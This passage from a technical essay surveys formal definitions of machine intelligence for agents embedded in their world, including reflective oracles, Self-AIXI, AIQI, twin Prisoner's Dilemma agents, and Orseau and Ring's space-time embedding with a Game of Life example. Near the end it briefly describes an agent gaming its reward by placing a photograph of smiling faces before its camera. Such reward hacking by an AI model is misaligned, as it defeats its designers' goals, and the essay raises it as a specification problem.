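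Joint AIXI still chooses its actions by a process outside its prior, so it is not guaranteed to learn to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They apply an earlier theorem about sequences in which every second bit copies the bit before it. For some of these sequences, the universal prior's predictions of the copied bits never converge to the correct values.

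On such a sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward falls short of 1 by more than some fixed amount infinitely often. If it drops to 0.9 or lower each time, then after 100 drops the probability assigned to the whole run of rewards is at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, and it continues to fall towards zero. This cannot happen to the original AIXI, which takes its actions as given and assigns the copying environment a fixed share of its prior. If that share is one in a thousand, the probability AIXI assigns to the correct run of rewards never drops below one in a thousand.

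The problem comes from the probability that the universal prior reserves for programs that stop producing output, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death. Suppose the prior gives 0.6 to the correct next bit, 0.1 to the wrong one and 0.3 to no further output. Normalising divides each bit's probability by their total, 0.7, which raises the correct bit's probability to about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter show that with a normalised prior, the probability of the correct next observation and reward tends to 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

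The discussion so far concerns only the prior. When joint AIXI runs, it chooses the actions itself, and it may never produce a sequence that it fails to predict. In the copying environment, for example, it has a strong incentive to output 1 forever, which is easy to predict. An ordinary program could not produce the damaging sequences because they are uncomputable, but joint AIXI is also uncomputable, so the same argument does not rule them out. It therefore remains open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

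Wyeth and Hutter also mention a variant that turns each hypothesis into an environment before averaging, so the agent's actions no longer shift the hypotheses' weights. The mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so the copying environment cannot defeat this variant. But the agent is still outside its own list of hypotheses.

### Reflective oracles

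In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they could not compute themselves. The usual oracles do not let an agent predict itself, because an agent that uses one to reason about ordinary programs is harder to compute than those programs. Predicting that agent takes a stronger oracle, predicting an agent that uses the stronger oracle takes a still stronger one, and so on without end. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this regress in 2015 with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

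Each question to the oracle consists of a program, an input and a probability p. The oracle answers yes if the program, when run on that input with access to the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule prevents a contradiction. A program could query the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

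- If q is less than ½, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, which makes q equal to 1.
- If q is greater than ½, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, which makes q equal to 0.
- If q is exactly ½, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. This is the borderline case, where the oracle may toss a coin, so everything is consistent.

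A program that tries to defeat the oracle's prediction of its output ends up choosing at random, as the oracle predicted. For programs that run forever without giving an output, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs so that the probabilities add up to 1.

An agent can use the oracle to find any such probability by repeated halving, and ten questions narrow it down to a range of about a thousandth. It can also use the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose action A is worth 0.7 and action B is worth 0.4. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ × (0.7 − 0.4 + 1) = 0.65 and asks whether this exceeds ½. The answer is yes, so it takes A. If the two actions are worth exactly the same, the oracle picks one at random. The agent needs the oracle for this step because calculating the two values to more and more decimal places would never settle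 a tie. The agent that makes the best choice is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle, and since its prior covers programs of that kind, it includes the agent.

Wyeth and colleagues build on this to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem for a very large set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to reasonable priors over the set. They prove that if players with such priors repeat a known computable game and see each other's moves, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. As players who care mostly about the current round learn to predict each other, heads and tails become equally good choices and the oracle breaks the tie, so each player ends up choosing heads about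 half the time without having set out to randomise.

Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. One of them assumes that every randomising strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, which makes only moves that the original makes with some minimum probability. The oracle's set does not meet this assumption, because it contains a strategy that goes through the list of programs and at each step makes a different move from the one the next program predicts. Every deterministic program on the list therefore makes at least one move that this strategy would never make.

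No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. A program can therefore approximate reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle. Someone could stop this program at any time, and it would approach the right behaviour if left running. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an advantage over the original AIXI, because only a version of the original that tolerates small errors is known to be limit-computable.

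The assumption that is hardest to justify is that all players consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ in how they break ties and complete non-halting programs. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify the assumption for separate agents. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is less of a problem for a single agent that predicts itself, since it can use one oracle for both its own actions and its environment.

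### Agents that learn their own policy

AIXI plans by searching through all future sequences of actions. Self-AIXI, proposed by Catt and colleagues in 2023, also learns about its own policy. It keeps one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about the policy it follows. At each step, it chooses the action that would be best if it then acted as it predicts it will.

For example, suppose going left earns 0.3 and ends the game, while going right earns nothing at first but leads to a choice between 1 and 0. If the agent thinks it has only a 20% chance of picking the 1, going right is worth 0.2, so it goes left. As it sees itself taking the larger reward in other situations, that estimate may rise to nearly 100%. Going right is then worth almost 1, so it goes right. The agent only compares its immediate options, but its predictions of its own behavior come to reflect earlier improvements,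 so it gradually behaves as if it planned further ahead.

Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI needs two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list of policies. They did not construct a list for which this holds, but Wyeth and colleagues constructed one from the policies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. The second is that the agent's predictions of itself are not much worse after an unusual action than after its normal ones. This could fail in the example, where an agent that always goes left might never find out how well it would choose on the right. Meulemans and colleagues report that the second assumption fails for mixtures based on the universal prior.

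In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove, without the assumption about unusual actions, that Self-AIXI comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour in the long run. They mainly study a new agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It predicts only how much reward it will collect over the next H steps if it takes a given action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but a small, fixed fraction of the time it acts at random. It learns the true total reward for an action only H steps later, so it adds these totals to its record at intervals.

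AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its list of hypotheses has to include the correct forecast for an agent that uses that list. The forecast depends on the list because AIQI's rewards depend on its actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee point out that a reflective oracle provides such a list. They prove that, given the grain of truth, AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within a chosen margin of the best possible. AIXI cannot match this for margins below a quarter of the maximum reward, because no deterministic policy can.

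Exploration matters even more when an agent does not know what game it is playing. A Bayesian agent may believe that some untried action would be disastrous, avoid it forever, and never learn that it was wrong. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling for unknown games. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. They prove that, with certain limit-computable strategies of this kind, the probability that each player is close to a best reply tends to 1 in any computable game. The players need not know the rules, how many other players there are, or even that other players exist.

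These guarantees are weaker evidence of intelligence than their names suggest. They compare the agent with the best policy available from its current situation, so they don't penalize irreversible mistakes. An agent that chose the wrong one of two doors and can never earn reward again counts as optimal, because no policy could earn more from there. Suppose AIQI acts at random on 1% of steps and has ten possible actions, one of which is to drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. Even if it never chooses this action deliberately, it will take it by chance after about 1,000 steps on average. If the model treats what follows as endless zero reward, AIQI satisfies the theorem from then on. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence counts total reward, so AIQI's score would be lower because of the reward it lost.

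### Beliefs about universes that include the agent

Self-AIXI learns about its own policy only from its actions and about its environment only from what it observes. This leaves out cases where the two are connected, such as when the environment contains a copy of the agent. Meulemans and colleagues define embedded Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses are whole universes. Each universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its observations and rewards, so the agent's own action can be evidence about what another agent will do.

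Such evidence makes sense when agents are functionally similar, meaning that their policies carry information about each other. This similarity may come from a shared creation process, as when two AI systems come from the same base model or two animals share genes. Agents with unrelated origins may also arrive at the same solution to a common problem.

Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity by comparing the weight of a universe with the weight it would have if the agent and its environment were independent. Suppose an agent and its opponent can each be a cooperator or a defector. The agent's prior gives 0.4 to two cooperators, 0.4 to two defectors and 0.1 to each of the two mixed pairs. Each player is then a cooperator with probability 0.5, so every pair would have weight 0.25 if the two were independent. The degree of similarity is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits, for a matching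 pair and log₂(0.1/0.25), or about −1.32 bits, for a mixed pair. The weighted average is 0.28 bits. If this average were zero, the agent would behave exactly like one that learned about itself and its environment separately.

The main example is the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a game between two copies of one program. The first number in each cell is the agent's reward and the second is its twin's.

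| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player matches the agent's action with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 3 − 2p for defecting, so the agent cooperates when p is above 0.75. With the prior above, p is 0.8, so the agent cooperates even though it isn't certain that the players match.

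Kundu and colleagues told the language models in their experiment how similar the other player was. An embedded Bayesian agent can learn this by playing. In one example, two identical agents repeat the game, and each cares only about the current round. At the start, each assigns probability α to the other being its copy and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. Given the payoffs in the table, an agent gains 1 by cooperating if the other is a copy and loses 1 if it isn't, so it cooperates once the probability it assigns to a copy exceeds one half.

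Suppose α is 0.2, so both agents begin by defecting. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. The record of joint defections has probability m if the agents are copies and m² if they are independent, so each defection favours the copy hypothesis. Credence in a copy is α / (α + (1 − α)m). If m falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one, two and three rounds, this credence rises from 0.20 to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56. It now exceeds one half, so both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if m never fell below 0.25, credence would never exceed one half, and two identical agents would defect for ever.

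If the other player is not a copy, the agent loses little in this example by treating it as one. Suppose the other player always defects. The agent cooperates once, earns 0 instead of 1, and sees that the moves differ. Identical deterministic policies cannot produce different moves here, so the agent drops the copy hypothesis and returns to defecting.

The main results depend on the setting and on what the agents' priors have in common:

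| Setting | What Meulemans and colleagues prove | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Any universe | The agent's predictions of its own actions and of its observations converge to the truth | Grain of truth |
| A known game, repeated for ever, with all moves visible | Each agent plays a best reply to its own beliefs, and those beliefs come close to matching what happens | Grain of truth, and a positive probability for every possible history |
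| The same kind of game | Play also comes close to an equilibrium judged by one common account of what would happen if an agent deviated | As above, and all agents share one prior |
| A game with hidden information and unknown rewards | Each agent plays a best reply to its own beliefs, which come close to matching what happens given its private history | Grain of truth, and a positive probability for every possible history |

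The last result is weak because, as Meulemans and colleagues prove, any set of deterministic policies in any environment is a best response to some set of beliefs that experience would never contradict. An agent can accurately predict what will happen and still be badly wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, two agents might sit still forever because each is convinced that moving would be catastrophic.

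Cooperation in the twin game doesn't show that an agent regards itself as part of the world either. In the more general setting, an ordinary Bayesian agent can also cooperate if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its move. It then cooperates because it falsely believes that its action causes the other player's, and nothing it observes will correct that belief.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior always connects the agent with its environment to some degree. They also argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours those in which the environment contains a copy of the agent. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two different agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while one with two identical agents takes little more than 1,000. But this compares only one particular pair of each kind. There are far more pairs of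 different programs than pairs of identical ones, and their weights add up. The total weight on copies therefore depends on how many extra bits it takes to express "run the same program twice" on the reference machine. Whether two identical agents cooperate could therefore depend on the choice of machine.

The framework also handles alteration better than AIXI does, depending on how the agent plans. Bensinger's pill, for example, gives a small reward but rewrites the agent's program. An agent that plans every future action as its own free choice overvalues the pill, even if its model of itself is perfect, because it ignores that model when it plans. An agent that plans one step ahead and then relies on its self-model can value the pill correctly, provided it predicts how it would act afterwards. It might learn to predict this by watching what the pill does to a similar agent.

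### No account of limited computation

A grain of truth for universes that contain such agents again requires an oracle. Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective oracle to this case and propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about the predictions of a single universal mixture, which covers programs that use those predictions. This avoids the need to redistribute the probability of programs that never give an output. However, all agents must have the same prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. They can do unlimited computation between questions.

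These constructions could extend the Legg-Hutter score by replacing its computable environments with those that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, and summing as before. Reflective AIXI would then have a score, even in worlds that contain other agents like it. But the total would depend on the oracle as well as the reference machine, since different oracles complete the same non-halting program differently.

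Like the original score, the sum would still score a policy, so it would ignore how long a program takes to choose each move. A limit-computable agent has no deadline by which its approximations must be good. Wyeth and Hutter see this as the most serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself. An agent with unlimited computation gains nothing by rewriting its code to run twice as fast, though a real program might gain a great deal.

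## Scoring a program that its environment runs and can change

A definition that gives a program credit for speed has to score programs rather than policies and specify the machine that runs them. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) divides an agent into a program and the machine that runs it, called the architecture. At each time step, the architecture passes the latest observation to the program, runs the program for a limited number of instructions and carries out the resulting action. If the program hasn't reached a decision by then, the architecture does nothing or repeats the previous action. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the architecture can run has a higher expected utility over the environments the designer has in mind.

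On a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move in each position, but it would lose on time. The computer can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. So a bounded-optimal program exists, even though nobody knows which one it is.

The best program depends on the machine that runs it. Russell and Subramanian discuss a mail sorter that has to route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds. One rule for reading addresses takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5 if it finishes in time, while another takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the faster rule and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the slower one. On a machine twice as fast, the expected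 scores rise to 0.375 and 0.455, so the slower rule is better.

Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is best. If players with unlimited computation repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times, their only equilibrium is to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player has few enough internal states.

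In this framework, the machine still stands outside the environment. It cannot break, and nothing outside it can alter the program.

### Moving the agent into the environment

Orseau and Ring begin by combining bounded optimality with the Legg-Hutter measure. Their agent has a fixed number of computation steps per turn and a fixed amount of memory, which holds its code and data. They call the contents of this memory a policy, but in the terms used here it is a program with its data. On each turn, the program outputs an action and the program that will run on the next turn. The new program might be the old one with the latest observation written into it, or a quite different program. If the program exceeds its limits, default values replace its output.

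The first program's score is its expected utility over the whole future, so it depends on both the program's actions and the successors it picks. This score is uncomputable, like the Legg-Hutter score, but the highest-scoring program is an ordinary one that runs within the limits.

At this stage, only the program can rewrite itself. Orseau and Ring next put its code and memory inside the environment, which they call space embedding. The program now merely proposes its successor, and the environment determines what runs next. It may install the proposal, alter a few bits or erase everything. Separate channels for actions and observations are no longer necessary, since the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly. (The diagonal environment described earlier comes from this stage.)

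An agent of this kind can in principle predict that engineers will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring point out that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can do this. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

In a companion paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study the problems that arise when the environment can access the agent's memory. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they found that an agent cannot always tell whether the environment has changed its memory. They also built a memory-altering environment in which every deterministic agent always gets a reward of 0, while an agent that picks at random among ten actions averages 0.1. Hibbard suggests that a realistic agent might have a small secure memory and use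 it to store codes that authenticate the rest of its memory.

In the earlier stages, a separate device computes the program's output, instantly and without limit. In the last stage, space-time embedding, the environment computes it instead. The agent no longer needs an explicit time limit, because the environment determines how much computation happens between one moment and the next. The agent can also benefit from improving the hardware it runs on. Orseau and Ring picture the environment as a Turing machine that uses the agent's tape like any other working memory.

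### The final equation

Let π₁ be the first program, and let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of a history up to step t − 1 is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ.

Here ρ gives the probability of each next state, the utility u is a number from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to at most 1, so the total stays finite. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, writes the same value without recursion, as the expected sum of γₜ × u over all steps. The best agent is the program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁).

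Without a limit on length, there might be no best finite program, since the programmers could always add instructions for one more possible world. Orseau and Ring therefore limit the program's length to l, the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. This limit applies only to π₁. After that, the environment determines how large the agent becomes, just as it determines how fast the agent runs.

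The symbol πₜ also doesn't always refer to a clearly separate program, because the boundary between the program and its surroundings may blur or disappear once they start to interact. Orseau and Ring describe the later πₜ as a window onto whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates, which can be the entire environment. The utility function doesn't have to appear anywhere in the program. Russell and Subramanian also place utility outside the agent and use it to describe the problem that the agent's designer has to solve.

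### Keeping a heart alive

Orseau and Ring's example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The first program is a small square of cells containing a special pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside the square and destroy the heart. The rules of the game involve no chance, but the programmers don't know what lies outside the square, so they can only assign probabilities to what will arrive.

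In a simplified version with invented numbers, there are three steps after the start, each with a weight of 1/3, and the programmers can write at most 100 bits.

- The idler takes 20 bits and does nothing. It loses its heart with probability 0.3 at each step.
- The builder takes 80 bits. It spends the first step working out where to put a wall. During that step, it loses its heart with probability 0.3, and with probability 0.2 a glider spares the heart but damages the code, which turns the builder into an idler. With the remaining probability of 0.5, it completes the wall. After that, it loses its heart with probability only 0.1 per step.

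The idler's heart survives the three steps with probabilities 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343, so its value is their average, 0.511. If the builder has put up the wall after the first step, the last two steps contribute (0.9 + 0.81)/3 = 0.57. If it has turned into an idler, they contribute (0.7 + 0.49)/3 = 0.397. Adding the 1/3 for surviving the first step to each case and weighting by the cases' probabilities gives the builder a value of 0.5 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.730 = 0.598.

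Other ways of scoring the builder give higher values:

| Assumption | Heart alive after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking takes no time, so the wall is there from the start | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| Thinking takes one step, but nothing can alter the code | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.567 | 0.632 |
| Thinking takes one step, and gliders can alter the code | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.503 | 0.598 |

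Only the last row counts what the program turns into. Orseau and Ring's definition therefore passes the test of alteration.

With a limit of 100 bits, the builder scores highest, and it may still grow to 150 bits once it is running. Suppose instead that the programmers could write 150 bits, enough to include a finished wall in the first pattern. The best "agent" is then an inert block, which scores 0.813 without computing anything because its programmers worked out where the wall should go. The score doesn't distinguish their work from the program's, so the definition fails the creator test.

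### Programmers inside the world

Once the first program is in place, everything it does follows from the environment's computation on its bits. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the first program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice. But the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent ultimately results from the initial conditions of the world. Orseau and Ring therefore ask, but do not answer, which environments are most likely to have produced a given set of bits. They note that this question cannot be expressed in the traditional framework, because there the agent exists from the first step.

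These remarks are hard to combine. The equation treats π₁ as a free choice, but a complete description of a world with programmers in it would also include the probability that they write each π₁. Suppose they have installed the same program on a second computer. If π₁ is evidence about the programmers, a different π₁ makes a different program on the second computer more likely. If changing π₁ means overwriting only the first computer's memory, the second computer's program stays the same. Either reading is possible, depending on how ρ is specified. The definition can represent a world that contains a copy of the agent, but it doesn't determine what else changes when the agent changes.

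### Keeping self-reference out of the score

An embedded agent's calculations change the world, so a full calculation of the consequences of its actions would have to include itself. Researchers use the oracles described in the previous section to give an agent a consistent model of itself. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by scoring each program from outside. They take the environment's probabilities as given, calculate how well each possible first program would do, and pick the best. Whether that program reasons about itself depends on what works best in its environment. The builder, for example, has no model of itself.

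The difficulty returns when an agent has to do the evaluating. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model to study agents that approve a change to their own code only after finding a suitable proof. If the agent's system for reasoning about its successors is too weak, the agent rejects obviously good changes, but if the system is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may accept obviously bad ones.

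Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, starts from the opposite premise, that an intelligent system must model the world with itself inside it. The proposed score, rare-valid lift, is the relative increase in the probability of futures that are valid but improbable if the system does nothing. Valid can mean, for example, that a future is physically possible or that a text makes sense. If a set of such futures has probability 0.001 without the system and 0.2 with it, the lift is (0.2 − 0.001)/0.001 = 199.

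Chattopadhyay proves that a high lift requires an accurate simulation. Suppose the system can multiply the probability of any future by at most 101, and its simulation identifies half of the rare valid futures, measured by their probability. The lift is then at most 100 × 0.5 = 50. Chattopadhyay also proves that if the simulation identifies nearly all of these futures and contains a policy that makes them more likely, the lift is close to the maximum that the system's powers of action allow.

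Both theorems concern lift as calculated inside the system's own simulation. The first also assumes that no policy can raise the probability of futures the simulation missed, which largely guarantees the result. But the builder achieves lift in the real world without simulating anything about itself. It raises the probability that its heart survives all three steps from 0.343 to 0.503, a lift of about 0.47. Survival is not a rare future here, but the same arithmetic applies to rare ones. The requirement for a self-model therefore comes from Chattopadhyay's premise, not from the definition of realised lift.

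### Does the definition assume too little?

The most common objection to space-time embedded intelligence is that almost everything depends on ρ, which Orseau and Ring leave open. Hibbard considers the lack of assumptions a strength, because the framework can express any way of embedding an agent. But it provides no way to calculate ρ, so Hibbard concludes that it cannot be the basis of a solution. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (2013), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes two problems with the Legg-Hutter score: it ignores the computation an agent uses, and it assumes that the agent cannot be damaged. She credits Orseau and Ring with proposing solutions to both, but finds their framework too general without constraints on ρ. Wyeth and Hutter think that the framework captures every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful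 theory of intelligence.

Orseau and Ring acknowledge part of this. They write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", and that for narrow tasks their framework may be a step backward from bounded optimality, since it hides the exchange of actions and observations. They defend its generality on the grounds that real agents have no special status in the world, so any assumption that separates an agent from its surroundings may leave out something important, such as that the agent can die. They also suggest treating ρ as a universal prior biased by what people know about the real world.

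In the heart example, this choice can change which program scores highest. Suppose the programmers also consider a calm world, where no gliders arrive but the builder has a 0.1 probability of accidentally destroying its own heart during construction. There, the idler scores 1 and the builder 0.9. If the programmers give the calm world a probability above about 46%, doing nothing becomes the best policy. Two people with different beliefs about the world can therefore use the same equation and get opposite rankings.

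A universal prior alone would not solve this, because the hypothesis that the agent's memory stays the same is about as simple as the hypothesis that a computer executes the memory's contents. A meaningless string that happened to contain the heart pattern could therefore score well, since the string would be likely to persist under the prior. For π₁ to count as a program, ρ has to include some facts about the hardware that runs it. Kosoy's replacement for ρ supplies these facts by starting induction from a provisional model of the universe.

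Leuenberger tries to avoid relying on such facts by treating a person's complete brain state as the agent and updating a universal prior on the current state alone. Given state a, another state b then has a weight of roughly 2^(−K(b|a)), where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b from a. Leuenberger argues that the present state already contains all the relevant knowledge, and that the shortest description of a real human brain state uses the laws of physics. This is at least plausible for a brain, which holds an enormous amount of information about the world. But an 80-bit program holds almost none, so the method would reveal very little about what will happen to it.

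Hibbard proposes instead that the agent learn a model of itself from experience. An agent with limited computing power cannot work out in advance what it would do with more, since this would take the computing power it lacks, and the environment keeps changing while it computes. Hibbard's agent calculates how well its past actions turned out and learns from this record to predict the value of new ones. If it made better decisions after earlier upgrades, it can learn that upgrades are valuable. It can also learn when to act at random, which helps against an opponent with enough computing power to predict it. But this is a design for an agent rather than a way of scoring agents, and it keeps the separate actions and observations that Orseau and Ring removed.

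The objection therefore succeeds against the equation as a practical measure, since it cannot rank programs until someone supplies ρ. The equation is more useful as a specification, because it identifies the information a measure for embedded agents requires and shows that a single probability distribution can represent facts about time, memory and damage.

### Two problems that remain open

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that Orseau and Ring's definition gives little insight into how an agent inside the world should form beliefs, because it requires a ρ that already describes our beliefs about the environment. Soares calls this the naturalized induction problem and divides it into three questions: which environments could contain a given algorithm, how to score the algorithm's predictions when it can build new sensors or make its surroundings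 easier to predict, and what prior should weight the environments. Even the first is difficult, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. The set of environments must also include the real world, whose physics may surprise us.

The naturalized interaction problem is to define how well an agent achieves goals from inside its world. Soares illustrates it with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and can take one by choosing action P. Action X cracks the box open and wins all ten, but finding X takes a very large amount of computation. If the box detects too much heat from the agent's computer, it destroys the prizes. No environment in the Legg-Hutter sum can represent this game, because the heat depends on how the agent computes its action and the environment receives only the action.

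Space-time embedding can represent a case in which a program that searches for X overheats and scores 0, one that settles for P scores 1, and one whose programmer already knew X and wrote it into the code scores 10. The new score distinguishes the searching program from the one with the built-in answer even if both compute the same policy, but it again rewards the programmer's knowledge.

Soares also asks what it means to consider a different action when the agent and its environment are both deterministic. Orseau and Ring vary only the initial program and then let the environment run, so they never need to change an action halfway through a computation. This works for comparing programs before they start, but it doesn't give a running agent a way to evaluate its own options.

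Specifying the agent's goal is also difficult. If an agent is rewarded whenever its camera shows smiling faces, an agent with a high Legg-Hutter score may simply put a photograph of them in front of the camera. Orseau and Ring can avoid this failure because their utility function can depend on the whole state of the world. But someone still has to specify which features of that state count as achieving the goal. Soares gives the example of an agent that should make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the true laws of physics do not describe the world in terms of atoms, the utility function has to identify whatever corresponds to them. How to do this reliably is still an open problem.

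### An agent made of cells

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, assume more about the environment than Orseau and Ring do. Their environment can carry out any computation and follows the same local rule everywhere, as the Game of Life does. An agent is a finite set of cells, some for input, some for output and some for its internal state. If everything that can affect the internal cells over some number of steps passes through the input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one that observes only part of its world.

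This restores the usual boundary between agent and environment while keeping the agent inside the world. The environment's rule updates the internal cells, so a glider that damages the agent counts as an input, as a message does. But the definition ties the agent to particular cells, so if the heart pattern drifted across the grid, as Orseau and Ring allow, it would leave the cells that define the agent.

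An embedded agent of this kind is always limited. An agent with ten internal cells, each on or off, has 1,024 possible states, so with constant input it must repeat itself after at most 1,024 updates. The environment has no such limit. Lewandowski and colleagues use this to support the "big world hypothesis", the idea that an agent should keep learning because the world is too large for it to learn completely.

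They measure an agent's ability to keep adapting by its interactivity. This is the Kolmogorov complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity of the same behaviour given its past, where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. Some approximate figures for 1,000 bits of future behaviour show how it works:

| Future behaviour | Complexity alone | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
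|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| New coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Complex, but mostly predictable from the past | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible interactivity has upper and lower bounds that both grow with the agent's capacity. They regard the link between interactivity and adaptability as a speculative thesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. An agent that records 1,000 coin tosses and then plays them back has an interactivity close to 1,000, though it has learned nothing beyond the recording. The heart with a finished wall, which survives better than the builder, scores near zero because it never does anything complex. Interactivity needs no utility function, but it therefore doesn't measure success at any goal.

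Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. One predictor stops learning at the start of a ten-step sequence of actions, while an identical one keeps learning. Interactivity is the frozen predictor's error minus the learning predictor's error. The agent is rewarded for actions that are hard to predict at first but easy to learn. It observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers.

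Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network for choosing actions. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, sustained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves. Making these networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot. Networks with the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Part of the difference may come from the training method, because differentiating through ten steps of a four-layer network is like training one with 40 layers, which can be unstable. The experiments had no external environment, and the agents ran on ordinary computers that nothing in the task could alter. They tested whether a network can keep learning from its own behaviour, but not how an agent copes with a world that can damage it.

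## Scoring a program as its creator's decision

Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* proposes a way to fill both gaps in Orseau and Ring's definition, the unspecified ρ and the missing counterfactual. She reworked the proposal about a year later in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014). She starts from the premise that somebody or something has to put a program into the machine, and treats the program as that creator's decision and its intelligence as the value of the decision. The score therefore measures how good each program is as an answer to the question "what should I program into my robot?"

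The creator need not be a person. Kosoy also applies the idea to natural selection, which does not deliberate, by treating the DNA of a species as its "decision". The idea depends on the program coming from a process inside the world, so that a different program would mean this process had turned out differently. Decision theorists disagree about how to value an option in such a case, and each of their theories leads to a different measure of intelligence.

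### A provisional model of the machine

Kosoy gives ρ the necessary facts about the machine through an innate model, N, which provisionally describes the universe and the agent's hardware. N represents the universe as a sequence of states, each coded as a number, and restricts how one state can follow another. A very simple N describes a computer whose memory changes according to the machine's rules, except for a few sensory registers that can take any value at any time. A richer N could also describe the robot's surroundings, or it could describe a grid like the Game of Life, in which the agent is a particular group of cells.

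Two other ingredients depend on N. A decoding rule finds the agent's program in the history of the universe, for example by reading the computer's memory at the start. A utility function gives every history a value from 0 to 1 based on what N describes. If N includes the robot's surroundings, the utility function can refer to smiling people instead of camera images, so putting a photograph in front of the camera doesn't raise the utility. If N covers only the computer, the utility function can refer only to the computer's registers, and the photograph can raise the utility again.

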